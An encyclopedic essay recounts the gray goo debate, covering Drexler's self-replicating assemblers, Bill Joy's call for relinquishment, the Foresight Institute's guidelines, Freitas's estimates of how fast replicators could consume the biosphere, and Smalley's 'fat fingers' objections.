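# Bill Joy, Eric Drexler and the Gray Goo Debate

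## What Joy took from Drexler's Engines of Creation

Gray goo is a hypothetical disaster in which machines that make complete copies of themselves without outside direction escape into the natural environment and multiply until they have consumed the biosphere. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler described it in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a popular book about building things atom by atom. The computer scientist Bill Joy cited it in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), an essay for Wired, as one of his main reasons why people should give up certain lines of research. Drexler's allies at the Foresight Institute, which he had co-founded to prepare society for such technologies, answered that people should develop them under rules. The chemist Richard Smalley answered that the self-replicating machines could never exist. In 2004 Drexler wrote, with Chris Phoenix, that nobody needs to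 build such machines to get the benefits he had promised.

Joy was well known in computing but an outsider to chemistry. He had been the principal designer of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and a lead developer of the Java programming language. According to Edge's short biography, *Bill Joy*, he co-founded the computer maker Sun Microsystems in 1982 and was its chief scientist until 2003. In the essay he calls himself more a computer architect than a scientist. He relied on Drexler's book and on physicists he knew for the nanotechnology.

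### Assemblers and the arithmetic of copying

Drexler's central idea is the assembler, a molecular machine that builds structures by positioning reactive molecules exactly where they should bond. Ribosomes in living cells do something similar when they follow instructions copied from DNA to link small molecules into proteins. Drexler proposed machines that would also follow instructions but could build with materials other than protein.

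In chapter 4, Drexler pictures a box with a stubby arm a hundred atoms long, about a million atoms in all. A device behind the box reads a tape and moves the arm. Conveyors bring energy and small groups of atoms, and the arm presses each group into place. To copy itself without help, the machine would also need the tape, the tape reader, equipment for processing raw chemicals, more arms to hold the work, and probably a simple computer of roughly 100 million atoms. Drexler's total is less than 150 million atoms, which he raises to a billion to leave a margin for error.

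Drexler bases his speed estimate partly on enzymes, the fastest of which process almost a million molecules per second. He also reasons that an arm fifty million times shorter than a human arm could move back and forth about fifty million times as fast. He therefore assumes a replicator can handle a million atoms per second. At that rate, a billion atoms take 1,000 seconds, or a bit over fifteen minutes, which is about how long a bacterium needs to replicate under good conditions.

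One such machine would make 36 copies by itself in ten hours. But each copy also makes copies, so after *t* seconds there are 2^(*t*/1000) machines, and after ten hours 2^36, or about 69 billion. Drexler adds that they would weigh a ton in less than a day and outweigh the Earth in less than two, though the bottle of chemicals would have run dry long before. His arithmetic is correct. A machine of a billion carbon atoms weighs about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, so reaching a ton takes some 65 doublings, or eighteen hours.

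The arithmetic assumes a bottle of prepared supplies, so it gives the rate of doubling only while those supplies last. It doesn't show whether any machine could find its supplies in soil, seawater or living tissue. Drexler describes both possibilities in the same chapter. He notes that a mechanical self-replicator built to depend on prefabricated computer chips, much as rabbits depend on vitamins in their food, would stay "on a firm leash". A few pages later he imagines assembler "seeds" that could grow spaceships "from soil, air, and sunlight".

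### The dangers Drexler described

In chapter 11, "Engines of Destruction", Drexler considers machines that could live outdoors on ordinary materials. He expects them to have an advantage over living things because evolution has kept life tied to DNA, RNA and ribosomes, while engineers can start again with better parts. He compares them to early transistor computers, which soon beat the most advanced vacuum-tube computers because transistors were the better device. He writes that artificial plants with leaves no more efficient than 1980s solar cells could crowd out real plants, and tough artificial bacteria that ate anything could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". People in the field called this the gray goo problem, though the replicators need not be gray or gooey. The name was meant to convey that a self-replicator could win an evolutionary contest and still be worth less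 than crabgrass. Drexler similarly warns that thinking machines could out-think whole societies.

The transistor comparison is weaker evidence than Drexler suggests, because engineers supplied transistorized computers with electricity and spare parts. A machine in a meadow would have to find its own energy, break down whatever material it landed on and survive the weather, while carrying the equipment to copy itself. Drexler gives reasons to think that physics permits such a machine, but none to think that anyone would make one by mistake.

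He did not expect that mistake himself. Most of his safeguards against accidents are simple:

- Researchers can keep early self-replicators behind several walls, or in laboratories in space. The machines would have no intelligence and no design for escaping.
- Designers can build in a counter that stops the copying after a fixed number of generations, or make the machines dependent on an artificial "vitamin" found only in the laboratory.
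- Designers can store the instructions in several copies, with repair mechanisms, and have the machine shut down before errors build up. Without lasting mutations it cannot evolve. Most computer programs simply fail when someone alters them at random, and Drexler expects the same of machines that run on programs.

Theft and deliberate abuse worried Drexler more because they involve an intelligent opponent. A government could use assemblers to build an arsenal quickly, or design self-replicators as weapons. To reduce the temptation to steal or reinvent the technology, he proposed distributing limited assemblers, which would make only what their designers programmed them to make and would not copy themselves freely. Inventors could work with the full technology inside sealed laboratories about the size of a thumb. These would let information out but not the machines, and any attempt to break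 in would destroy the contents.

Drexler proposes active shields, systems of nanomachines that would find and destroy any dangerous self-replicators that appeared anyway, much as white blood cells fight germs.

### How Joy came back to the book

Joy first read *Engines of Creation* in the mid-1980s and enjoyed it. He writes that it gave him "a sense of calm", because if abundance was coming, he did not need to stay up all night solving the problems of the present. He liked to describe the book's wonders to people who had not heard of them and then ask them, as homework, to design a vampire using nanotechnology and, for extra credit, an antidote.

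In October 1989 Joy spoke at the first Foresight conference, which Drexler chaired. The Foresight Institute's program, *The First Foresight Conference on Nanotechnology*, lists his talk as "What could we do with a trillion processors?", so his main subject was computing. According to his essay, he also told the audience that scientists could not simply do their science and ignore the ethics. Afterwards physicists persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon, and he moved to Colorado to work on the software that became Java.

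Two conversations changed Joy's mind. In the autumn of 1998, the inventor Ray Kurzweil convinced him that intelligent robots were a near-term possibility. In the summer of 1999, the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, in which single molecules serve as circuit elements, had become practical. This news led Joy to reread *Engines of Creation*, and he was dismayed at how little he remembered of its section on dangers.

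Joy was still cautious that October in a short talk to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Joy (2000), in *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads*, mentions "runaway nanotechnology", but his example is Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*. He names Drexler only as one of several writers who describe dangers alongside benefits. He expects nanotechnology to make goods much cheaper "in the next century", and he asks for a discussion. He gave the date for assemblers and called for giving up research only six months later, in Wired.

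### From molecular electronics to assemblers

Joy wrote, "The enabling breakthrough to assemblers seems quite likely within the next 20 years," but what he had heard about from Hasslacher was molecular electronics. That same year, in *An Interview with Bill Joy*, he told Casey Walker that molecular electronics works much like the electronics of the time, at a scale about three thousand times smaller. It would provide the computer on Drexler's list of parts, but not the arm, the tools at its tip, the conveyors or the chemical processing, which are the parts that define an assembler.

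Joy expected money and computing power to close the gap. He thought molecular electronics would become very profitable within the decade, and that the profits would draw investment into all of nanotechnology. Molecular electronics would also keep computers improving for another 30 years, so that by 2030 people could design matter on machines a million times as powerful as a personal computer of 2000. This is a reasonable account of how a field speeds up, but investors fund what they expect to sell, and a company can make and sell molecular circuits without building a machine that places molecules one by one.

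Joy's one piece of experimental evidence on self-replication is a peptide, a chain of 32 amino acids, that helps make copies of itself. He took it as a hint that self-replication might be more widespread in nature than people had thought, and harder to control. But the chemists supplied the peptide with two ready-made fragments, which it only had to join, so the experiment has little bearing on self-replication outside the lab.

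The twenty years ended in 2020 without an assembler. Drexler's own Foresight Institute, which would have been glad to announce one, says in *1989*, a retrospective for its fortieth anniversary, that artificial molecular machines now win Nobel Prizes while self-reproducing systems remain "the frontier". Joy had dropped part of his reasoning by December 2003. In 2000 he had counted on molecular electronics to sustain the growth in chip performance until 2030, but in *Hope Is a Lousy Defense* (2003) he told Spencer Reiss that conventional silicon had at least a decade of improvement left and that the steady growth might end around 2014.

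### The sentence about a laboratory accident

Joy quotes Drexler's gray goo passage at length but omits two sentences without marking the gap. In those sentences, Drexler writes that people have evolved to love a world rich in living things, so they have no reason to value gray goo merely because it could spread, and that by preventing it they would prove their evolutionary superiority. The quotation ends with Drexler's warning that "we cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers". Joy then comments that gray goo would be a depressing end to the human adventure, and "one that could stem from a simple laboratory accident".

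Drexler never wrote that sentence, but it soon appeared under his name. Robert Freitas's *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), also dated April 2000, introduces the passage with "As Drexler first warned" and prints Joy's comment as its last line. (Ecophagy is Freitas's term for self-replicating machines consuming an ecosystem.) Freitas omits the same two sentences, so he almost certainly copied the passage from Joy's essay and not from the book. The mistake is easy to make in web copies of the essay, where quotation and comment run together. Joy complained to Reiss in 2003 that web readers could not easily tell his words from those he was quoting, though he had the Unabomber in mind.

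The error attributes to Drexler nearly the opposite of his view. He wrote that certain accidents would be intolerable, then explained why competent designers could rule them out. Joy's sentence makes the disaster sound like a simple laboratory accident, and he describes no chain of events that would lead to it. Freitas himself, on the same page as the misquotation, judges machines able to eat the biosphere "highly unlikely to arise solely by accident".

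Joy knew about the safeguards and calls some of them naive, but his Wired essay discusses only the active shield. It does not mention the counters, special diets, limited assemblers or sealed laboratories that Drexler had also proposed. Drexler later complained about this sort of reading in general. In a letter that opens the anniversary edition, *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler (2006) says that public fear of gray goo began with a misreading of the book, in which he had explained that sensibly designed machines would need specially prepared materials and be "useful but harmless". That is fair for sensible designs, but the omnivorous bacteria in Joy's essay also came from Drexler.

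### The case for relinquishment

Joy's argument for giving up research does not depend on a laboratory accident. It also holds if someone releases the machines on purpose, and this version is stronger.

Joy begins with self-replication, which he regards as what nanotechnology, genetic engineering and robotics have in common. A bomb explodes once, but "one bot can become many", so the size of the original act doesn't limit the harm. In an interview for Salon's *Killjoy* (2000), he added that nobody could recall a self-replicator after its release, whereas even a nuclear war would leave some life on Earth.

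Nuclear weapons required rare materials and large plants, which governments could guard. Joy argues that the new technologies would require only knowledge, which people can copy freely. He calls the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". In May 2000, the day after the "I Love You" computer virus struck, The Harvard Crimson reported him as saying that someone might soon distribute a "self-propagating bomb" just as easily.

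Joy does not think defense would solve the problem. He told Walker that a defender has to stop every attack, including kinds no one has seen before. He also objects that nothing could prevent Drexler's active shield from developing something like an autoimmune disease and attacking the biosphere. He does not say how this would happen, but the worry is serious. A shield against every kind of self-replicator would have to be present everywhere and distinguish dangerous ones from harmless ones, and every living cell is a self-replicator.

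If no one can undo the harm, control the materials or intercept the attack, the only option left is to act before the knowledge exists. Joy calls this relinquishment, which means limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain knowledge. Drexler had argued in 1986 that attempts at suppression would fail. Joy's model is the American decision to abandon biological weapons unilaterally, followed by the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. He writes that the United States had realized that such weapons take enormous effort to create but that rogue states and terrorists could then easily duplicate them, so it was safer not to create them.

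Joy admits that verification would be hard. Inspectors have to distinguish forbidden work from legitimate work. Radioactivity and test explosions helped them do this for nuclear weapons, but nanotechnology has no clear line between commercial and military use. So he asks for a system like the one for biological weapons but "on an unprecedented scale", covering computer networks as well as laboratories, with new protection for companies' trade secrets. Scientists would take something like a Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it. He accepts that all this would reduce privacy and freedom of action.

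The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention fits Joy's proposal badly in two respects. Its signatories gave up weapons but continued biological research, while Joy wants to limit knowledge itself. The convention also included no inspection system, so it offers little guidance on verification, the problem Joy finds hardest.

The claim that knowledge is enough has a deeper problem, which is that a design for a self-replicator harms no one until somebody can build it. Joy assumes that people will be able to. He told Salon that within 20 or 30 years, people with vastly more powerful computers would "have the ability to manufacture whatever they can design". If so, the danger comes from giving everyone unrestricted manufacturing tools, and a society could restrict the tools. Joy partly grants this in the same interview, where he says that people's actions, the information or the tools have to be restricted.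 Drexler's limited assemblers are a restriction on tools. Joy needed to show that they would fail, but he did not try to argue, for instance, that someone would break the locks or build an unlocked machine independently.

Joy was also unsure whom to fear. He told Salon that he worried about "crazy people", not commercial companies. But he told Walker that he was less concerned about a James Bond villain than about an ordinary business venture that ended in a disaster nobody foresaw. Inspectors can visit companies, but they have much less hope of finding one malicious person with a computer, which is the case where Joy's argument is strongest.

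### Joy on nanotechnology after the essay

In May 2000, Joy spoke at the headquarters of the National Science Foundation while President Clinton was asking Congress for $274 million for nanotechnology research. "I won't work on nanotechnology," he said, as William Jackson reported in *Sun's Bill Joy doubts good things will come in small packages* (2000). He accepted that the field promised great benefits but said that the people working in it were ignoring the dangers.

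By 2003 Joy had written two book manuscripts on the subject but published neither, because he was not satisfied with his remedies. He told Reiss that he stood by everything in the essay. Investors kept putting money into nanotechnology, he said, because they would not have to pay for the damage if something went wrong. But he no longer stressed inspections. When Reiss suggested that he was calling for the kind of government control he disliked in the war on terrorism, Joy answered that scientific communities should police themselves.

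Joy joined the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins in 2005. A year later the firm announced a $200 million initiative for defense against pandemics and biological attack. Gregory Huang (2006), in *How much do we need to know?*, presents the initiative as Joy acting on his message about limiting access to dangerous information and technologies. In his TED talk that year, *What I'm worried about, what I'm excited about* (2006), Joy said that more technology could not solve the problem he had raised in Wired, and asked for better policy, including the use of markets. Christine Peterson, in *Bill Joy on steering the future to lower-risk*, passed his remarks on to the Foresight Institute's readers as a useful contribution, whether or not they agreed with him. Joy seems to have said little in public about nanotechnology since, and he has not withdrawn the forecast about assemblers.

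## The Foresight Institute's reply: develop it under rules

Joy's critics inside nanotechnology mostly agreed with him that people could build self-replicators and that some of these would be dangerous, but they disagreed with him about the remedy. Many of them belonged to the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit educational organization in Palo Alto, California, which dates from 1986 and grew out of Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*. Drexler had written there that nanotechnology would eventually seize public attention, and that people's chances would be better if a sound set of ideas had begun to spread by then. The institute was still quoting that passage in June 2000, in the press release *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology*. When Joy told an interviewer that society had never really discussed giving such power to individuals, an editor of the institute's weblog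 headed the item "Foresight IS having this discussion", on a page titled *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*.

The institute and a research foundation, the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, jointly issued a set of rules called the Foresight Guidelines. Individuals made the sharper attacks on relinquishment. Ralph Merkle, an adviser to the institute who worked at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, gave one of the first replies to the Wired essay at a Stanford symposium with Joy on April 1, 2000. The computing pioneer Doug Engelbart (2000), in *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*, passed on a notice calling Merkle "Foresight's own". Glenn Reynolds, who taught law, sat on the institute's board. Tihamer Toth-Fejel, an engineer who had met Drexler in the 1970s, wrote on his own behalf. Ray Kurzweil, whose talk of intelligent robots had first alarmed Joy, was an outside ally.

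### The case against relinquishment

Merkle's main argument against a ban is that some people would not obey it. In an interview that the institute excerpted in *Merkle to ACM*, he said that relinquishment, "unless it is absolutely 100 percent effective, is not effective at all". If 99.99 percent of people complied, the other 0.01 percent would develop the technology. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, similarly warned that bans on broad fields would drive the work underground and give terrorists and other irresponsible people "a monopoly on deadly expertise".

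Merkle's argument leaves out how much work there is to do. In 2000 the institute itself said the full development of nanotechnology was decades away, and Freitas thought that machines able to eat the biosphere would take "a lengthy period of purposeful focused effort". One researcher in ten thousand, cut off from journals, suppliers and colleagues, would take much longer than the other 9,999 working together. A government could do much better. Neil Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, cites China's research program as a reason to doubt that limits in open countries would slow anyone else. Merkle's argument is therefore good against a treaty that a major power might secretly break, but much weaker as a warning about small groups, unless somebody else has already done the difficult research for them.

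The Biological Weapons Convention, which Joy cites as a precedent, supports the worry about governments. Jacobstein writes that violations were under way on a massive scale "before the ink was dry", presumably referring to the Soviet program. But an earlier version of the Foresight Institute's Guidelines suggests that moral repugnance might have held back biological weapons even though they are fairly easy to make, so a norm may still be worth having when some states break it.

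Drexler had made a different point in *Engines of Creation* in 1986, writing that only policing "on a totalitarian scale" could stop development indefinitely. On this view a ban might work, but nobody should accept the policing it would require. Joy accepted some of that policing when he called for inspections of laboratories and computer networks, though he never said how far the inspectors could go. Toth-Fejel asked how Joy would guarantee that nobody else pursued nanorobots "without turning into a wolf yourself".

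Reynolds was more concerned with timing. In a passage the institute reprinted as *Dangers of Nanotech "Relinquishment"*, he suggested that dangerous uses may have the advantage while nanotechnology is new, but that people could probably contain them once it matures. Limits on research might delay the constructive technologies and so lengthen the "window of vulnerability". This would follow only if the limits slowed defenders more than attackers. Joy also denied that defenders would catch up, having written in Wired that nobody could build shields against these technologies "in the time frame of interest", and that the side effects of developing such shields would be at least as dangerous as the threat. His only example of such a side effect was the autoimmune problem. Toth-Fejel (2000) conceded more here than the other critics did in *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, which prints Joy's whole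 essay with his own comments between the paragraphs. He agreed that malicious replicators would be difficult to defend against, and added that people still understood mammalian immune systems poorly.

Kurzweil and Toth-Fejel both took comfort from computer viruses, which are self-replicators that people have learned to live with. Kurzweil put the damage at much less than a tenth of one percent of the benefit of computers and networks. However, antivirus companies often learn about a new virus from its first victims, and learning about gray goo that way would be too dangerous. Kurzweil answers that people would respond far more intensely to a lethal threat. They surely would, but the response would help only if they had time to make it.

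Defenders of nanotechnology also argued that giving it up would do harm. Kurzweil asked whether anyone would tell cancer patients that work on their treatments had to stop. The institute's weblog page *Nobel chemist* even cited Richard Smalley, who had said that the world could not sustain its population with current technology and needed "more technology, not less". These are good reasons not to give up nanotechnology as a whole, but weak ones for keeping machines that can survive outdoors, since nobody needs those to treat cancer.

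### The Foresight Guidelines

Drexler, Merkle, Jacobstein, Reynolds, the institute's president Christine Peterson and seven others began the Guidelines at a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999, more than a year before Joy's essay. They were still debating whether the text was ready for wide publication when the essay appeared. In May 2000 Jacobstein, who chaired the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, led a discussion of version 3.6 and invited Joy. Joy made several suggestions, including that developers be required to carry insurance. The institute published the first public version, 3.7, on June 14.

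The Foresight Institute's main rules on self-replicators in that version were these:

- Artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment".
- Designers should build in safeguards, such as dependence on an artificial fuel or "vitamin", a termination date, or a need for broadcast instructions.
- A machine that carries its own blueprint should keep it encrypted, so that any copying error scrambles it. Replicating systems should also generate audit trails.
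- Suppliers should, whenever possible, provide the means of developing molecular manufacturing only to responsible parties who have agreed to the Guidelines. Finished products need no such restriction.

The vitamin and the protection against mutation came from Drexler's book, and the broadcast instructions were Merkle's idea. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) explains that living things and Drexler's original assembler both carry a complete set of plans, but a manufacturing system does not have to. In Merkle's broadcast architecture, the machines receive their instructions from outside, so a stray machine cannot copy itself. By April 2000, Mike Linksvayer had objected that if people can broadcast instructions to nanobots, security bugs will let someone broadcast bad ones (quoted in *RE*, a mailing-list message by Brown, 2000).

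Under the earlier Guidelines, replicators "must not" be able to live in the wild, but evolution within a self-replicating manufacturing system is only "discouraged". In 2004 the Foresight Institute tightened this in version 4, which requires that self-replicating machines be unable to evolve. By then Drexler and Phoenix had argued that manufacturing needs no self-replicators, and version 4 added a rule calling for designs without them. It also turned the Guidelines into scorecards, on which researchers, companies and governments rate their own compliance with each point from 0 to 5.

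Enforcement remained mostly a plan. The drafters proposed cheaper insurance for organizations that certified their compliance, and legal liability for misuse. They also wanted violators to have a harder time getting technology and customers. Later versions might add laboratory certification, random inspections and stiff penalties. Jim Von Ehr, the head of Zyvex, said that even military agencies should require a pledge of adherence before funding advanced work. The drafters' model was the National Institutes of Health's rules on recombinant DNA, under which privately funded laboratories had voluntarily continued to submit their experiments for review. This is a fair precedent for careful scientists who want to avoid accidents, but not for people who want to do harm.

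Jacobstein admits that open discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation made it hard to win acceptance for the Guidelines. Pat Gratton, a member of the institute, applied categories from the writer Jane Jacobs to the people at a Foresight gathering. Gratton found plenty of idealists and traders but almost no "Guardians", and concluded that the group would probably neglect the concerns that came naturally to Guardians. The institute now keeps an April 2006 draft of the Guidelines in its online archive. Its 2026 anniversary retrospective still treats self-reproducing systems as a goal.

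### Kurzweil's narrow relinquishment

Kurzweil pointed out that the rule against replicators in the wild is a kind of relinquishment. He supported it and also suggested a ban on physical self-replicators that contain their own codes for replication. He called this "fine-grained" relinquishment and wrote that he and Joy differed only on the "granularity", meaning how broad a field people should give up. He wanted regulators, technological "immune" responses and computer-assisted police surveillance as well as voluntary rules.

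It is hard to tell how broadly Joy wanted to relinquish technology, because he never listed what to give up. He wrote that if people could agree on where they were headed, "then we might understand what we can and should relinquish". He was also willing to help with the Guidelines, and commented on them again for version 5 in 2005. The two sides are close on the kind of disaster he described to Walker, an ordinary business venture that goes wrong. A company that follows the rules won't build a machine that can survive outdoors, and its insurer has a reason to check. Insurance has a limit, though, because no insurer could pay for the loss of the biosphere.

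The remaining difference is about knowledge. Under Kurzweil's rule, engineers would learn how to build molecular machinery and promise not to build one kind. Joy thought that once the knowledge and tools were widespread, somebody would break the promise. Merkle's 0.01 percent are a problem here too, because even if 99.99 percent of developers obeyed the rule, the rest could still build a replicator. The institute can reply that the law-abiding majority would by then have the technology too and could defend against a replicator, but its case then depends on that defense working.

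Jacobstein acknowledges that a "sophisticated and determined adversary" can get around most guidelines and built-in controls, and that stopping one may take active monitoring and an artificial immune system. He also accepts Joy's objection that such a system could attack what it was meant to protect, if skilled attackers reprogrammed it. He replies that natural immune systems have the same flaw and animals are still better off with them. This is a good answer for a species, which survives the deaths of many individuals, but it is less reassuring about a single system protecting the only biosphere.

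### Freitas's calculation

Freitas, who also reviewed the Guidelines, estimated how much time there would be to mount a defense. He begins with the smallest self-replicator he thinks plausible, which has about 70 million atoms and weighs 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms. At roughly a million operations per second, it could copy itself in about 100 seconds. He puts the world's biomass at 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, about 23 percent of it carbon, so machines made mostly of carbon could reach a total mass of about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms.

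If *M*₀ is the starting mass and *τ* the copying time, the mass after time *t* is *M*₀e^(*t*/*τ*). Reaching the final mass *M* therefore takes *τ* ln(*M*/*M*₀), which is 100 × 76, or 7,600 seconds, a little over two hours. The formula applies if every new part starts working as soon as it is finished. If each machine had to be complete before it could help make others, the population would need about 109 doublings, or three hours.

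The machines would also have to travel. At a typical wind speed of 10 meters per second, they would need about a month to cover the Earth from one release site, but only 40 minutes from a million evenly spaced sites. Freitas concludes that dispersal doesn't rule out a very fast conversion. But a laboratory accident would release machines in one place, so only someone who deliberately scattered them around the world could come near the two-hour figure. A shortage of some element could also slow the copying. The designs of the time used so much sulfur that waiting for it might make each copy take up to 41 times as long.

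Waste heat is a tighter limit. Freitas uses Drexler's estimate that building a kilogram of product gives off about 100 megajoules. In Freitas's simplified model, the Earth's surface is at 281 kelvins (8°C) when it radiates as much energy as it receives from the Sun. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so at 285 kelvins the planet would radiate about 10¹⁶ watts more, roughly a thousand times all the power people were generating in 2000. To keep warming to 4°C, the machines could not give off heat faster than this, and Freitas finds that the conversion would take 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months. He chose 4°C because it is near the point where climate scientists would notice the warming at once.

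The 20-month estimate appears to be about four times too long. It corresponds to 5 × 10²³ joules, or 100 megajoules for every kilogram of biomass on Earth. Drexler's figure applies to each kilogram of finished product, and by Freitas's own account only about 23 percent of the biomass could become machines. Applying the figure only to that portion gives 1.2 × 10²³ joules and about four and a half months for the whole conversion. Freitas's estimate that burning the entire biosphere would release about 10²³ joules also supports a lower total, because machines living on biomass could not release five times the energy it contains. He mentions that a more realistic figure for how well the Earth's surface radiates heat would add about 40 percent to the time, which brings the corrected estimate to a little over six months.

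Several months is still long enough for people to notice the machines, which would have to slow down while nearly all life was intact. In an example where Freitas lets the surface reach 27°C, they hit the heat limit after converting 0.001 percent of the biomass. The correction therefore shortens the warning time but doesn't eliminate it, and two other assumptions matter more.

Drexler thought that nearly reversible chemistry might reduce the energy required to 0.1 megajoules per kilogram. That would shorten the 20 months to 14 hours, or about three hours if the heat is attributed only to the machines. Freitas knew of no design that could do this. He also calculated that living things, after eons of evolution, use about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they fix, so the higher figure is reasonable for early machines that consume varied materials.

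The other assumption is that the machines would cause only 4°C of warming, but nothing forces a designer to keep to that limit. If the machines could heat the surface to the boiling point of water, Freitas's formula would give about 16 days, or four days with the corrected heat. He replies that hotter machines are easier to detect, which is true, but four days' warning would help only people whose defenses were already in place.

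Freitas also considers machines that would grow somewhere else before attacking the biosphere. Some might live on methane in the seabed, where he thinks their heat would reveal them before they had used a billionth of the carbon there. Others might build themselves from rock using sunlight, but they would need at least 2.6 years to match the mass of living things. The hardest case for his claim about early detection is "gray dust", airborne machines that live on sunlight and carbon dioxide. They would dim the Sun by a detectable 1 percent after 1.85 days and block all sunlight about three and a half hours later. Freitas hopes that better dust monitors would spot them much sooner. He proposes removing them with nanorobots that carry fine nets. If 88 kilograms of these nanorobots were launched from each of a million sites, they would sweep the atmosphere once in about a day.

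An attacker might also let machines multiply quietly and then switch them from copying themselves to killing. Freitas wants defenders to catch them while they are still copying. As an illustration, he imagines inspecting every cell on Earth, apart from bacteria, about once a year, which would take 10²¹ nanorobots. His example puts numbers on Drexler's active shield and shows what Joy meant about the scale of the problem.

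Freitas weakens two of Joy's objections. Joy said a defense would have to recognize threats nobody had seen, but a satellite can detect a hot spot whatever kind of machine is causing it. Joy also feared the shield would attack the biosphere. Freitas would prefer defenders that cannot copy themselves, so a faulty one could do damage but could not multiply. Neither point helps unless the defenders are built in time, and building them would require technology about as advanced as the attacker's.

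Freitas recommends continuous infrared satellite surveillance of the Earth's surface and a long-term research program on detecting and countering dangerous replicators. He also calls for an immediate international moratorium on experiments with artificial life in nonbiological hardware, by which he means machines that forage and copy themselves on their own. The moratorium is close to Kurzweil's narrow relinquishment, but it goes further than the Foresight Guidelines, whose drafters endorsed no treaty. Freitas exempts software simulations because he considers them essential for preparing a defense. Joy wanted to limit knowledge as well, which might include a good simulation of a gray goo machine.

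## Smalley's claim that assemblers are impossible

Richard Smalley thought that self-replicating machines of Drexler's kind could never exist, so nobody needed to give them up, as Joy wanted, or write rules for them, as the Foresight Institute did. Smalley was a chemist at Rice University in Houston who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for the discovery of buckminsterfullerene, a hollow molecule of sixty carbon atoms. Physics Today's *The larger world of nano* calls him an early proponent of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the federal program for which President Clinton was seeking money when Joy's essay came out.

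Smalley saw gray goo as a threat to public support for that program. In a 2000 statement, reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *Richard Smalley derides concept of nanobots*, he called self-replicating nanobots "an impossible, childish fantasy" and said that they should not scare people away from nanotechnology. He also praised the field for striving to build "one atom at a time", which sounds much like the ability he would soon declare impossible. The Foresight Institute later claimed that he had attacked assemblers because Joy's essay endangered government funding. He plainly had that worry, but he also had technical reasons that don't depend on his motives.

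### The 2001 article

Smalley gave his reasons in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, an article in the September 2001 issue of Scientific American. He first asked how much a single assembler could make if it placed a billion atoms per second. It would need 19 million years to produce a mole, the chemist's standard quantity of about 6 × 10²³ atoms, which for carbon weighs 12 grams.

If the assembler can copy itself and consists of a billion atoms, it can make a copy in one second. After a minute of doubling every second, there would be 2⁶⁰ assemblers, or about 10¹⁸, and together they could make a mole of product in half a millisecond. Assemblers would therefore have to copy themselves to be useful, which raises the fear of gray goo.

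Drexler and his colleagues objected that Smalley's assembler was a thousand times too fast. *Nanosystems*, Drexler's 1992 technical book, assumes about a million operations per second, and they said a diamond-like machine running at Smalley's speed would overheat and decompose within milliseconds. They were right about the figure, but correcting it strengthens this part of Smalley's argument. At a million atoms per second, a lone assembler would need 19 billion years to make a mole, longer than the age of the universe. The sixty doublings would take about 17 hours instead of a minute.

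Smalley then argued that no such assembler could work. The electrons that bond atoms respond to the position and identity of every atom nearby, so an arm that inserts one atom disturbs the others. He estimated that five to 15 atoms take part in an ordinary reaction, within a space about a nanometer (a billionth of a meter) across. To control the reaction, the machine would need an arm for each atom. But the arms are also made of atoms, so that many would not fit in the space. Smalley called this the "fat fingers" problem.

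Smalley's "sticky fingers" problem is that an atom will bond to the arm carrying it, so the arm often cannot release it in the right place. Smalley called both problems fundamental and unavoidable. He compared chemistry to love, writing that pushing a boy and a girl together does not make them fall in love.

The fat fingers argument depends on the assumption that every atom near the reaction needs its own arm. Smalley gave no reason for this. Atoms in a solid or a large molecule already have neighbors holding them in place, and chemists routinely get the product they want without gripping any atoms.

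### The replies of 2001 and 2003

Later that year, Drexler and seven colleagues, including Freitas, Merkle, Jacobstein and Peterson, wrote a rebuttal that the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing posted online. Freitas and Merkle repeated its argument in their 2004 book. Many reactions have only two reactants, they wrote, so a machine can hold one on a surface and bring the other to it with a single "finger". Ho and Lee had already done this with a scanning tunneling microscope, an instrument that brings a sharp tip so close to a surface that a small current flows between them. If single atoms or small molecules proved too hard to handle, ordinary chemistry could supply parts of 10 to 100 atoms for the machine to put together.

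They accepted that some reactions would suffer from sticky fingers, but saw no reason why all of them should. Their main counterexample to both problems was the ribosome, which builds proteins in cells and could not work if the two problems were fundamental.

Ribosomes are a good answer to Smalley's claim that the obstacles are fundamental. They also make the proteins that go into new ribosomes, so molecular machines can build molecular machines. But a ribosome works in water, forms one kind of bond, and leaves the finished chain to fold by itself. It is weak evidence that a dry machine could build diamond or a wide range of other materials.

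In April 2003 Drexler sent Smalley an open letter, which the Foresight Institute published. He wrote that his proposal "is, and always has been" to position reactive molecules mechanically, not to manipulate individual atoms. He argued that assemblers, like enzymes and ribosomes, would not need "Smalley fingers". He also rejected Smalley's way of calming the public, warning that false claims of impossibility would eventually fail and expose researchers to a backlash. He saw the potential for abuse as a reason for the United States and its allies to do the research first.

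Drexler was right about his own design. Even in *Engines of Creation*, the arm handles small groups of atoms, and *Nanosystems* contains nothing like Smalley's crowd of fingers. Smalley had some excuse, because Drexler promised control over the arrangement of atoms in his popular writing and said much less there about the chemistry. But Smalley was criticizing a scientific proposal in print, and the technical version had been available for nine years.

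### The letters in Chemical & Engineering News

Smalley replied in December 2003, when the American Chemical Society's news magazine printed Drexler's open letter followed by three new letters. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced the exchange and noted Smalley's fear that speculation about dangers would weaken public support.

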